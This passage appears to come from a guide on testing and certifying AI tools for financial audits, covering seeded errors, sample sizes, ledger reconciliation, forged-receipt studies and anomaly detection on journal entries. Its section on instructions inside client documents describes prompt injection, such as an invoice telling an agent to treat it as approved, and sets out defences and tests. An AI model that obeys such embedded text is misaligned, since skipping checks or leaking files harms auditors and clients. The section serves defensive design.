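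Diverse test cases matter because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly. If every test document comes from one well-run client, the firm learns little about how the tool will perform on other clients' documents.

Past audits are a good source of realistic documents. *AI in audit* gives a hypothetical example of a firm that tests its tool on both real and synthetic data, and gets authorisation from the companies whose records it uses. But a past audit file lists only the errors that the team found. A tool that finds the same errors will appear to have perfect recall, even if it and the team both missed others. If the tool finds an error that the team missed, the test will count it as a false flag until somebody rechecks the document.

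Seeded errors, which the firm plants in the data, reduce this problem. The firm might take 300 sales that auditors have checked carefully and change 59 so that the recorded year no longer matches the year of delivery. It then knows the right answer for these 59 and can use the other 241 to measure false flags.

When someone plants an error such as a wrong date, that person can supply the label. Other labels require judgement, such as whether a contract carries a high risk of misstated revenue. For these, two experienced auditors should label each case separately, without seeing the tool's output, and a third can settle disagreements. None of the three should have built the tool.

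The firm should also look at how often the labellers disagree. Suppose each of two auditors marks 20 of 200 contracts as high risk, and 12 contracts are on both lists. They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%. But of the 28 contracts that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 12. If the tool disagrees with the final label on one of the 16 contracts the auditors disagreed on, it may not be wrong, so the firm should report the tool's results on those contracts separately.

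Summaries and other free text need a different kind of label. The FRC suggests judging them against structured criteria to reduce bias and inconsistency. For example, before labellers read the tool's summary of board minutes, they could list the matters it must include.

### Keeping the answers away from the model

A tool that can search earlier working papers may find the file where auditors recorded the correction. The firm therefore has to remove the test answers from every source the tool can reach, including shared folders and the internet. It should also make sure nobody has used the same cases as prompt examples or to fine-tune the model (train it further).

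The tool can also find planted errors by picking up traces of the editing. If somebody edits 59 invoices on one afternoon, the files may all carry the same modification date, or the new figures may appear in a slightly different font. Testers can check for this by making harmless edits to some of the correct invoices in the same way. If the tool flags these far more often than untouched invoices, it is probably detecting the editing.

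Developers can also leak the answers without meaning to. If they see which errors the tool missed, they will adjust the prompt until it finds them, and the next score on the same errors will be too high. The firm needs one set of cases for development and another that the developers never see.

Even tests on new errors can mislead if a firm tests enough versions of a tool. A tool that misses 5% of errors has a 4.8% chance of finding all 59 errors in a test. If a firm tests ten versions with that miss rate, each on a new set of 59 errors, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The firm should choose a version first, then test only that one for certification.

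### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

The simplest way to plant an error is to change one field, but such errors are too easy to catch, so the tool's recall on them will be higher than on real errors. If the firm changes the invoice date but not the due date, the tax return or the customer's order, the tool may detect that the records contradict each other. A real mistake may run through all of these records, because one wrong entry often feeds the rest of the system, and a manager who is hiding something will try to make the documents agree.

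Testers can also plant only the errors they can imagine, which tend to be ones that auditors already know about and that the tool's designers had in mind. However, a random change can sometimes be harder to find than a real error. A single altered invoice, for example, lacks the pattern left by a faulty system that misdates every sale from one warehouse.

A firm can make seeded errors more realistic by copying real errors from past audits and carrying each change through every record it would have affected. It can then compare how often the tool finds seeded errors and real ones. If the tool finds 57 of 60 seeded errors (95%) but only 14 of 20 real errors from old files (70%), the seeded errors are probably too easy. With only 20 real errors, the tool's true miss rate on errors like these could be as high as about 50%. Even that figure may be too low, since the test includes only real errors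 that auditors found.

A good score on seeded errors is evidence only that the tool can find errors like the ones planted. A bad score is more conclusive, because a tool that cannot find simple planted errors is unlikely to find well-hidden ones.

### How many seeded errors a firm needs

The reasoning behind the sample of 150 in the first section also applies to seeded errors. A tool that really missed 5% of errors would find 59 in a row with probability 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. So if it finds all 59, the firm can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. The general formula for a test with no misses is

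number of seeded errors = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − highest acceptable miss rate)

rounded up. For a 1% limit, this gives 299. If the tool misses one or more errors, the firm has to find the miss rate at which so good a result would have only a 5% chance. For one miss in 59, this is the rate *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 59 × *p* × (1 − *p*)⁵⁸ = 0.05

which is about 7.8%. The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one.

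| Seeded errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

A firm that wants to keep the miss rate below 5% and can accept one miss should therefore plan from the start to test the tool on 93 errors. It should not test 59, see a miss and then add 34 more, because stopping early after a good result and continuing after a bad one makes the tool look better than it is.

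These limits apply to the test's mixture of errors as a whole. If the 59 planted errors are divided among five types, with about 12 of each, catching every error of one type shows only that the tool misses less than 22% of that type. A firm that needs a 5% limit for split deliveries has to plant 59 split deliveries.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the firm creates 60 test errors by altering ten delivery notes in six ways each. If the tool's success depends mainly on whether it can read the note, the firm has effectively run about ten tests. With a perfect score on ten tests, the upper limit on the tool's miss rate is 26%.

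### Why checking unflagged items reveals little

A firm could run the tool on a real ledger instead of planting errors, then check a random sample of the entries it did not flag. This avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic. But if errors are rare, the sample will almost always contain none, whether or not the tool works.

Suppose the tool leaves a million entries unflagged, and auditors check 299 of them without finding an error. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong, but that still allows for almost 10,000 errors.

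Suppose the ledger contained 100 errors and the tool missed every one. A sample of 299 entries would have a 97% chance of including none of them, so a useless tool would pass this test almost every time. If the tool had found 80 of the errors, auditors would have to check about 139,000 entries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the remaining 20.

Sampling can still help if auditors target it. When a tool gives each entry a risk score, they can sample from entries just below the flagging threshold, where missed errors may be more common. If ten of the 20 missed errors are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged entries, a sample of 299 from that group has a 26% chance of including at least one. But this method cannot reveal errors with low risk scores.

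A clean sample may also be enough to support a conclusion about the account, even though it shows little about the tool. For example, the monetary unit sample from the first section supports a conclusion about total sales whatever the tool's miss rate.

### Models whose answers vary

A language model may give different answers if given the same document twice. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, a data analytics director at the audit firm RSM UK who contributed to the FRC's guidance, told ICAEW that no firm can guarantee the exact output it needs every time. Running each test case once measures average performance, but it doesn't show which errors the tool always misses and which it misses occasionally.

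Suppose a firm runs a tool five times on each of 60 seeded errors, and it misses the error in 15 of the 300 runs, or 5%. It may have missed the same three errors every time or 15 different errors once each, and the remedy depends on which. If the misses are random and independent, the firm can run the tool twice and follow up anything that either run flags, which reduces the miss rate to 0.25%. If the tool always misses the same three errors, a second run will miss them too.

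Following up every flag from two runs also increases false flags. With the 2.1% false positive rate from the first section, two independent runs would wrongly flag about 4.2% of correct items. A firm could instead run the tool three times and accept the majority answer. If the runs' mistakes were independent, this would reduce the miss rate from 5% to 0.7% and the false positive rate from 2.1% to 0.1%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because the runs share a model and a prompt.

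The FRC suggests making repeated attempts to reduce the effect of this randomness. Many models also have a setting called temperature, which controls how much their answers vary. A low setting makes the tool more consistent, but it may then give the same wrong answer each time.

When calculating the confidence limit, the firm cannot count 300 attempts on 60 errors as 300 separate tests. It should decide in advance which run to count and use the others to measure consistency. If auditors will use the majority answer from three runs, the firm has to test that answer.

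### Setting a tolerance

The FRC leaves each firm to judge how many deficiencies it can accept and how serious they may be. That judgment depends on what auditors will use the output for and how closely they will review it. The firm should set these limits before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieved.

Suppose the firm wants no more than 5% of wrongly dated sales to get past both the tool and the reviewer. If reviewers catch half of the wrongly dated sales that the tool misses, the tool can miss 10%, and a perfect score on 29 seeded errors is enough. Without a review, the tool needs a perfect score on 59. However, the firm has to test the reviewers too, and a reviewer who looks only at flagged sales will catch none of the tool's misses.

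A miss rate doesn't reflect the size of the errors, so the firm can add a rule that the tool fails if it misses any seeded error above a certain amount. The firm also needs a limit on false flags.

### Limited release and monitoring

When piloting tools with a few teams, some firms in the FRC review chose lower-risk audits and avoided public interest entities, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. This limits the harm if the tool fails. But these audits may be easier, so success on them does not show that the tool will work on a bank's audit.

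A pilot is also the firm's first good chance to look for misuse, such as teams using the sales tool on excluded businesses or treating an unflagged sale as proven. According to the FRC, a firm may respond to such problems with stricter rules on when and how teams use the tool.

The regulator suggests that firms monitor a tool after release for the quality and consistency of its outputs, patterns of failure, unexpected behaviour and its effect on audit quality. The 2025 review found that the six firms generally monitored only their more widely used tools, and mainly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing. None formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. A tool could have become worse at finding errors without changing the usage figures.

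Errors that the tool missed but other audit procedures caught are better evidence. Firms could collect these centrally, since a single team may see only one. They could also run a fixed test every month. Suppose a tool normally misses 2% of errors, and the firm gives it 30 seeded errors each month. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one miss is 45%, so a single miss is weak evidence that the tool has got worse. The chance of two or more misses is 12% at the normal rate, but 82% if the miss rate has risen to 10%. Two or more misses would therefore justify a larger test.

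The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (July 2026) called on firms to keep certification and monitoring in step with their use of AI. FRC inspectors had seen only limited use of generative AI on audits in the past year, although AI-enabled transaction scoring and evidence matching were increasingly common. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI in audits, which should provide more current evidence than the 2024 procedures.

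### Recertification

A certification applies to a particular version and use of the tool. The FRC says a firm may recertify when an update materially changes performance, when auditors want to use the tool for something materially different, or when problems appear. A firm may also recertify because standards or firm policy have changed, or because time has passed.

In 2024, most of the six firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they typically relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when recertification was needed. Two firms asked these people to confirm every year whether there had been significant changes or issues, and one required recertification at least every three years. The FRC welcomed the three-year limit as a backstop for stable tools. Three years is too long for the limit to be the main safeguard for a language model, which a vendor may replace several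 times in that period.

Some firms can avoid unplanned changes by freezing the model so that it stops learning before auditors use it. This is harder with a bought tool that the vendor updates continuously, without version numbers. The FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures that such a tool remains appropriate. The monthly test described above is one way to check this, although the tool could still change between tests.

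When a new version arrives, the firm should run both versions on the same cases and compare the results error by error. Suppose the old version found 285 of 300 seeded errors and the new one found 288. The new version may have found 12 additional errors but missed nine that the old one had caught. If all nine are split deliveries, the firm should not release the update for companies that often split their deliveries, even though overall recall has improved.

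Auditors who want to use a tool for a new purpose need to test it again with new cases. For example, the sales tool's old test set can't show whether the tool would catch purchases recorded in the wrong year, because it contains no supplier invoices or goods-received notes. The main risk may also run in the opposite direction, since a company that wants to inflate its profit will record sales too early but purchases too late.

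## Checking that the ledger and documents are complete and genuine

Even a certified tool can test only the data it receives. Suppose the wholesaler exports the year's ledger to a file and the export leaves out a batch of sales. An anomaly detector could examine every entry in the file and find every error there, but it could not check the missing sales.

The file may be missing entries that are in the ledger. The auditor can discover this by comparing the file with the company's balances. The ledger may also be missing transactions that took place, such as a supplier's bill that nobody entered. The balances won't include these transactions either, so the auditor has to look for them outside the ledger.

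### Reconciling the file to the ledger

The auditor starts with a roll-forward, which checks that each account's opening balance plus the year's entries equals its closing balance. The opening balance comes from last year's audited accounts, the entries from the exported ledger file, and the closing balance from the trial balance, which lists the balance of every account. The trial balance has to come straight from the accounting system, because one calculated from the exported file would agree with that file even if entries were missing.

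For the wholesaler's trade receivables, the money its customers owe, the roll-forward might look like this (ignoring VAT):

| Trade receivables | £ |
|---|---:|
| Opening balance | 6,200,000 |
| Plus invoices in the file | 49,640,000 |
| Less customer payments in the file | −49,100,000 |
| Calculated closing balance | 6,740,000 |
| Closing balance in the trial balance | 7,100,000 |
| Difference | 360,000 |

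The sales account starts the year at zero and shows the same gap, with £49.64 million in the file against £50 million in the trial balance. This suggests that invoices are missing, because an invoice affects both accounts. Comparing the file's total debits with its total credits would not have revealed the problem, since each missing invoice removes an equal debit and credit.

The accounts include these £360,000 of sales and may state them correctly, but no test has covered them. The auditor should obtain the missing entries and rerun the tests even though the gap is below the £1 million tolerable misstatement, because a small net difference can hide large entries that offset each other.

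Reconciling the accounts won't reveal missing entries that cancel out. If an employee recorded a false £500,000 sale in June and reversed it in July, and the export omitted both entries, every account would still reconcile. So the auditor also compares record counts. Here the accounting system reports 400,000 lines and the file contains 399,760. The auditor should count again after loading the file into the AI tool, because any transfer can lose rows. A file of exactly 1,048,576 rows has probably been cut off, since that is the most an Excel worksheet can hold.

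Gaps in number sequences help the auditor identify missing entries. In the wholesaler's file, the journal numbers jump from 31,400 to 31,521. The 120 missing journals have two lines each, which accounts for all 240 missing lines. Some gaps are harmless, for example when a system reserves a number for a draft that someone later cancels. Entries missing from the end of a sequence leave no gap, so the auditor also compares the last number in the file with the last one in the system.

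Finally, the auditor checks the extraction settings, such as the dates, subsidiaries and types of entry. The wholesaler's settings might show that somebody left out one warehouse. A common mistake is to select only entries created by 31 December, which excludes year-end adjustments entered in January.

The export settings matter even when the other tests pass, because if the person running the export has no access to a confidential ledger, the file, the record count and the trial balance may all omit it. AUASB's *Additional Considerations that May Inform the Auditor When Selecting Journal Entries*, part of an Australian auditing standard, points out that journal entries may also pass through several IT systems. The auditor therefore has to compare the combined total from all the systems with the published accounts. Watching the export, or running it with read-only access, is also safer because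 someone who wants to hide an entry could edit the file afterwards.

None of this needs a language model, because fixed rules can do the arithmetic.

### Finding transactions that never reached the ledger

A perfect reconciliation shows only that the file matches the ledger. To find transactions missing from both, ACCA, an accountancy body, recommends the test described in the first section, which traces underlying documents to the ledger. AI can extend this test from a sample to every document. Suppose a tool compares 16,700 deliveries in the shipping log with the wholesaler's invoices and finds 45 deliveries without one. Some may be free samples or replacements, and the rest may be unrecorded sales.

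But the log can be incomplete too, especially if the person who controls it also controls the ledger. A carrier's delivery records are better evidence, as long as nobody at the company has changed them before the auditor sees them.

### External information that passes through the company

In June 2024 the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, to deal with this risk. The paragraph covers electronic information that a company receives from an external source and gives to the auditor, such as bank statements, purchase orders and shipping records. It took effect for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies it first applies to the 2026 audit.

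The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must also test either the information or the company's controls over it. The PCAOB (2024) explains that an auditor can test the information by comparing it with what the company originally received or with a copy obtained directly from the source. If the company has changed the information, the auditor evaluates the effect. Reformatting a European date as an American one may be harmless, but altering a quantity may make the record unreliable.

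Audit firms found the testing requirement unclear. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents them in the US, asked for written guidance or targeted amendments, arguing that discussions with PCAOB staff were not enough (CAQ, 2025).

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) followed two months later. Under it, an auditor may not need the separate test, depending on the risk of material misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other procedures. The PCAOB will not treat the missing test as a violation if these factors lead the auditor to conclude that there is at most a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. The auditor still has to understand the source and the company's process, exercise due care and document the work.

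The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) illustrates when an auditor might need to test the reliability of external information supplied by the company. In one example, an auditor tests low-risk operating expenses made up of many small transactions with unrelated vendors. The company stores the vendors' PDF invoices as it received them, so the auditor does not test their reliability separately. In another, the auditor compares all settled sales with a bank feed that the company's software has converted into a different format. Here the auditor must test either the company's controls or the data, for example by comparing some of the receipts with bank statements already found reliable. Without this test, a tool could match every sale to an altered feed and flag nothing.

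In the PDF example, an invoice that was already false when it arrived could pass, because paragraph .10A is about whether the company modified what it received. The auditor may also have only the company's word that it stores invoices unchanged. That may be acceptable for small, low-risk expenses, but less so if one employee can both add vendors and approve their invoices.

### Mistakes in what the AI reads

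Even a complete set of genuine documents can reach an AI tool in a faulty form.

| Source of the mistake | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Software reads £1,860 as £1,360 or skips a page | The lines don't add up to the total, or page counts differ |
| Field mapping | The import puts the invoice date in the delivery-date field | Every sale from one system appears to have been delivered on its invoice date |
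| Retrieval | A search finds last year's price list, or 20 of 34 contract amendments | The tool cites a document with the wrong date, or too few documents |

Scanning mistakes are often scattered, so the auditor needs checks that run on every document, such as checking that each invoice's line items add up to its total. This won't catch a misread date, so the auditor should also compare some of the extracted dates with the images.

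A mapping mistake usually affects every record from the same source, so tracing even five entries from each system back to the original screen will expose most of these mistakes. A roll-forward won't detect swapped dates, because the amounts are still right. An unusually clean result can also be a sign of a mapping mistake. In the example above, the tool that looks for sales recorded in the wrong year would compare each invoice date with itself and find no errors.

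Retrieval mistakes are harder to notice because the tool may extract accurate information from the wrong document. The auditor can have the tool list every document it used, then compare that list with the company's index.

### How well people and software detect fake documents

AI can now generate a whole receipt or change one figure on a real one. It is unclear how often such forgeries appear in company accounts. Published warnings about invoice fraud do not link documented cases to a named image model, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

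Reviewers remember only the fakes they noticed, so their experience can't show how many they missed. Some accountants doubted in 2025 that such fakes would get past a proper review. Ian Pay told ICAEW that November, "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." Experiments published since then are less reassuring.

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones. They also asked 30 people to rate how realistic the receipts looked on a five-point scale, and counted a rating of three or less as a judgement that the receipt was fake.

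| Judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |

Even a detector that matched the best of these results would raise mostly false alarms in an ordinary audit. If 100 of 100,000 receipts were fake, a detector with Claude's error rates would find 97 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 genuine ones, so only 1.4% of its flags would be right.

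The main clue that an image was AI-generated was wrong arithmetic. The image generator drew plausible digits without calculating them, so the items often did not add up to the subtotal. People spent a median of 14 seconds on each image and judged only its appearance, so their performance is a poor guide to how auditors with a calculator would do. Arithmetic errors will probably become a less useful clue as generators improve.

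Altered documents are harder to detect than wholly generated ones, because nearly everything on them is real. For *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to change one field on each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Two specialised detectors had scored 0.96 and 0.98 on older kinds of forgery, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the AI edits they scored 0.751 and 0.563, while GPT-4o scored 0.509. Training the detectors on AI edits, which the researchers had not done, might help. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a later experiment with a newer image model, in which people identified the fakes only 50.1% of the time.

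Professional experience was little help in spotting forgeries in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, a small study by Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026). They used AI agents to replace the name, address and identifying numbers on real bank, pay and tax documents. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know that the files were forged, made 132 judgements. Only 14 (10.6%) included a valid concern, and all 14 came from identifying numbers that didn't match, not from edits that looked wrong.

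Reviewers were weak at comparing documents with each other. They raised a valid concern in nine of 23 cases where a number conflicted within one file, but in only five of 78 where the conflict was solely between files. Software can compare files systematically, but it would find no mismatch if a forger used the same false number throughout.

The study had no genuine files, so it cannot show how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. All three research papers share an author, Simiao Ren of Scam.ai, which develops document-fraud detection products and benefits if people believe that human review fails.

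People also mistake genuine documents for fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, people judged real receipts and lists to be synthetic 51.3% of the time, often because of creases or warped paper. Auditors should therefore treat a suspicious appearance, or a detector's flag, as a reason to investigate and not as proof of forgery.

### Confirming directly with the third party

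The stronger response is to check the document with the bank, customer or supplier that supposedly issued it. Even if a forged bank statement looks perfect, the bank's own records will show the real balance. Ren and colleagues recommend independent evidence of this kind, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* advises checking the issuer and the underlying record through an authenticated channel.

Suppose the wholesaler's books show that a customer owes £80,000. To ask the customer to confirm the debt, the auditor must find the customer's address independently, because the contact details on a false invoice may lead to the forger. The auditor must also send the request and receive the reply without the wholesaler handling either. If the customer reports owing only £65,000, the £15,000 difference may be a payment still in transit at the year end, which the auditor can check against January's bank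 receipts. If nobody replies, the auditor looks for other evidence, such as later payments shown on a statement obtained from the bank.

Confirmation can also reveal transactions missing from the ledger. Asking a supplier to confirm a recorded balance may not expose an omitted bill, so the auditor can request a full statement of account instead. The auditor should also send requests to regular suppliers with a recorded balance of zero, since the company may owe them money it hasn't recorded.

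A reply can still be wrong, because a customer may be colluding with management or a clerk may agree the balance without looking it up. Auditors also rarely have time to confirm every balance. If five of the wholesaler's 300 customers were fictitious, a random selection of 60 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. AI can improve those odds by identifying customers with unusual patterns, such as large December sales and no later payments.

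### Instructions inside client documents

A document's wording can also mislead an agent. A language model receives both the auditor's instructions and the client's document as text, and may not reliably distinguish between them. If an invoice contains an instruction to treat it as approved, the agent may follow the instruction instead of reporting it. Somebody may have hidden the text to deceive the auditor, or it may be an innocent note to the company's staff.

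The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that only reads invoices might skip a check, while one that can also search the audit file and send emails might disclose confidential information.

Designers can limit the risk by separating data from instructions. One component reads the document but has no access to email, other files or the audit plan. It returns only fixed fields, such as the supplier, date and amount, and ordinary software rejects anything in the wrong format. The orchestrator receives these fields but not the full document. It takes instructions only from the auditor, and the workflow engine blocks any action the auditor has not authorised.

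Even with this separation, the extracted data can be wrong. Hidden text could cause the reading component to return £9,400 instead of £94,000, which is a valid amount in the right format. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors by comparing the amount with the ledger and the bank payment. Fields that must contain free text, such as a description of the goods, can still contain an instruction, so the orchestrator should treat them as untrusted.

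A firm can test these defences by planting harmless instructions in sample documents and checking whether the agent follows them. If the agent finds such text in a real client document, it should stop and show the passage to the auditor. Deleting the text and continuing could destroy evidence that someone tried to interfere with the audit.

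## Screening every journal entry and following up the flags

Once the exported file agrees with the ledger, the auditor can screen every journal entry in it. A journal entry records a transaction or adjustment on two or more lines, with debits equal to credits. When the wholesaler sells goods for £10,000 on credit, its bookkeeper debits trade receivables and credits sales. Each line shows an account and an amount, and usually a tax rate, a short description and the user who posted it. An entry also has several dates. The test ledger that Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) built for *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* has three dates for each entry. Users type in the date of the document and the date that determines the accounting period, and the system records when they made the entry. Someone who backdates an entry can choose the first two dates but not the third.

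Most entries are routine, and the company's controls cover them. But a senior manager can bypass the controls by posting an entry by hand or telling a bookkeeper to do it. Auditors call this management override. For example, if the wholesaler's finance director moves £600,000 of repair costs from expenses to the equipment account, the year's profit rises by £600,000 before depreciation and tax. No invoice or payment changes, so the journal entry may be the only trace.

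The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to test whether journal entries are appropriate. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it first covers the 2027 audit for companies that report by calendar year.

### Fixed rules

Auditors commonly select entries with fixed rules, such as one that flags every entry posted late at night. The rules are cheap to run, and staff can explain each flag to the client, but the rules produce too many flags.

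Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues measured this on a synthetic ledger of 51,076 journal entries, covering one year at an invented company that trades in garden tools. Their four rules picked out the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above €1,500, entries made ten or more days after the document date, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours. They then planted 573 anomalies, for example by changing an entry's user or account to create a combination that did not otherwise occur.

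They also tried an isolation forest, a statistical detector that repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual entries end up on their own after fewer splits than ordinary ones.

| Method | Anomalies found, of 573 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 573 | 10,019 | 5.4% |
| Isolation forest | 554 | 5,546 | 9.1% |
| Only entries that both flag | 554 | 1,214 | 31.3% |
| Isolation forest that also sees the rules' results | 573 | 1,881 | 23.3% |

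The precision figures here are calculated from the counts. The paper reports higher figures, such as 0.62 for the last row, because it averages the precision for anomalies with the nearly 100% precision for normal entries.

The rules flagged a fifth of the ledger. The researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules would select, so the rules' perfect recall is meaningless. This also helped the method in the last row, because the isolation forest received a hint about where every anomaly lay. In a real ledger, some errors will match none of the rules. Following up only the entries that both methods flag would shorten the list but could not add an error that the rules had missed.

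### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The middle layer is too small to store every entry, so the network has to learn the patterns that most entries share. It then reproduces ordinary entries well and unusual ones badly. The difference is the reconstruction error:

reconstruction error = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

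Here *k* is the number of columns that describe an entry, *x*ⱼ is the true value in column *j*, and *x̂*ⱼ is the network's reconstruction of it. Each account and each user has its own column, which holds a 1 if the entry involves it and a 0 if not. Suppose the columns are the sales account, the rent account, Ann and Ben. Ann normally posts sales and Ben posts rent. A sale by Ann is (1, 0, 1, 0). If the network returns (0.98, 0.02, 0.97, 0.03), the error is 0.00065. A sale by Ben is (1, 0, 0, 1). The network has rarely seen this combination and might return (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which gives an error of 0.26, 400 times as large.

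*Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to journal entry testing. The researchers distinguished global anomalies, which contain a rare value such as a seldom-used account, from local anomalies, which combine common values in a rare way, like the sale by Ben. Auditors told them that global anomalies were often errors. The researchers considered local anomalies a higher fraud risk because people who commit fraud try to imitate normal activity.

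The researchers planted 95 anomalies in a real ledger of 307,457 lines and 100 in another of 172,990 lines, both from SAP accounting systems. To find all of them, the autoencoder had to flag 167 lines in the first ledger and 619 in the second, so 57% and 16% of the flagged lines were planted anomalies. The best of four older methods had to flag 343 and 716 lines. In a separate comparison of network sizes, the same autoencoder design had to flag 482 and 1,080 lines.

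These results are probably too favourable. The researchers chose each method's settings by checking which ones found every planted anomaly, but an auditor has no list of anomalies to check against. The global anomalies were also easy to spot because they contained values that appeared nowhere else in the ledger. However, the researchers calculated precision by counting every flag on an entry they hadn't planted as false, and some of those flags were useful. They included entries in the wrong account, entries with no currency and rent payments that differed slightly from the usual amount.

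Auditors also need to know why the network flagged an entry. *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space* (2019) called such networks' lack of interpretability a major drawback and proposed a variant that sorts entries into groups an auditor can sample from.

Newer tests show that the threshold and the data encoding matter as much as the network. On the garden-tool ledger, an autoencoder found only 138 of the 573 anomalies. The researchers had set it to flag the 1% of entries with the highest error, or 511 entries, so it could not have found all the anomalies even if every flag had been correct.

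In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) asked what an auditor with time to check only 100 entries would see. They took four real client ledgers, ranging from 3,461 to 279,975 postings, and altered 1.5% of the postings using five types of change: an extreme amount, an extreme payment period, an account nobody had used before, an opposite account nobody had used before, and an unusual pair of accounts.

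On the largest ledger, the autoencoder's first 100 flags contained 98 planted anomalies on average. About 96 of the 98 were postings to a never-used account, so the auditor would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds of anomaly. A firm that looked only at precision would have missed this problem. A simpler detector, which measures an entry's distance from its nearest neighbours, found only 34 anomalies, but they included at least two kinds.

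The encoding partly explains this. Each never-used account got its own column, which the autoencoder could not reproduce. Never-used opposite accounts did not get their own columns, and all nine detectors missed nearly all of them on three of the ledgers. On the smallest ledger, the best detector found 15%.

The researchers also used a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries with 850 planted anomalies of eight kinds. For five of the nine detectors, including the autoencoder, at least 96 of the first 100 flags were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities. An auditor would probably dismiss them quickly, but reviewing them would use up the time set aside for follow-up.

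One kind of anomaly was a payment matched to an unrelated transaction. None of the 20 examples looked odd on its own, because the error was in the relationship between two entries. Even a model that learned from labelled examples ranked none of them in its top 1,000. The researchers then compared each payment with the entry it referred to and counted differences in user, description and amount. This simple check ranked all 20 in the top 1,000, which gives firms a good reason to keep some fixed rules even if they buy a more advanced detector.

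### Language models

A language model can read an entry's description as well as its numbers and codes, but it cannot tell from one entry what is normal for the company. A rent payment of £48,000 may be routine for one wholesaler and unusual for another. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) therefore supplemented each entry in the prompt with statistics on the ledger's amounts, how often each user appeared, and the verdict of an isolation forest. The model returned its own verdict and a short explanation. The researchers did not train the models on ledgers.

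They first tested the method on 5,000 entries from an earlier version of the garden-tool ledger, with 50 planted anomalies. Some of the results were:

| Method | Anomalies found, of 50 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |

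Mistral 8B did much better than the isolation forest whose verdict it received. But the larger Mistral model raised 59 times as many false flags with the same prompt, so a firm can't assume a method that works with one model will work with another. Picking the best of several models after the test also makes that model look better than it is. With two misses in 50, Mistral 8B's true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

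The second test used 5,000 transactions from a real ledger, but nobody knew which were wrong, so the researchers used fixed rules to label 329 as anomalous. Gemma 7B flagged 256 of these and 32 others, so it largely agreed with the rules. If any of the 32 was a real error that the rules had missed, the test counted it against the model.

This test is more useful as evidence that context matters. With the full prompt, Gemma 2B flagged 323 of the 329 transactions. Without the statistics and the isolation forest's result, it flagged only 23. When the researchers removed only the isolation forest's result, Gemma 7B's false flags rose from 32 to 1,973, although the counts for that run add up to 5,300 transactions instead of 5,000.

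Most of the models were small enough for a firm to run on its own computers, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do. A stronger model would still need the context, and an auditor would still need to check its explanation because, as Kadir and colleagues warn, the reason a model gives may not be what led to its verdict. An auditor can use the explanation to decide where to look first, but it is not evidence that the entry is wrong.

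### How rare errors produce false flags

All these studies planted far more anomalies than most ledgers are likely to contain, except Schreyer's, which planted fewer than one per thousand lines. The anomaly rate has a large effect on precision.

Suppose a ledger has a million entries, of which 100 are misstated. A tool with 90% recall finds 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 correct entries:

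precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If each flag takes 15 minutes to follow up, the team needs about 2,500 hours, or 28 hours for each misstatement it finds. A lower false positive rate changes this dramatically:

| False positive rate | False flags | Precision | Hours of follow-up |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 2,522 |
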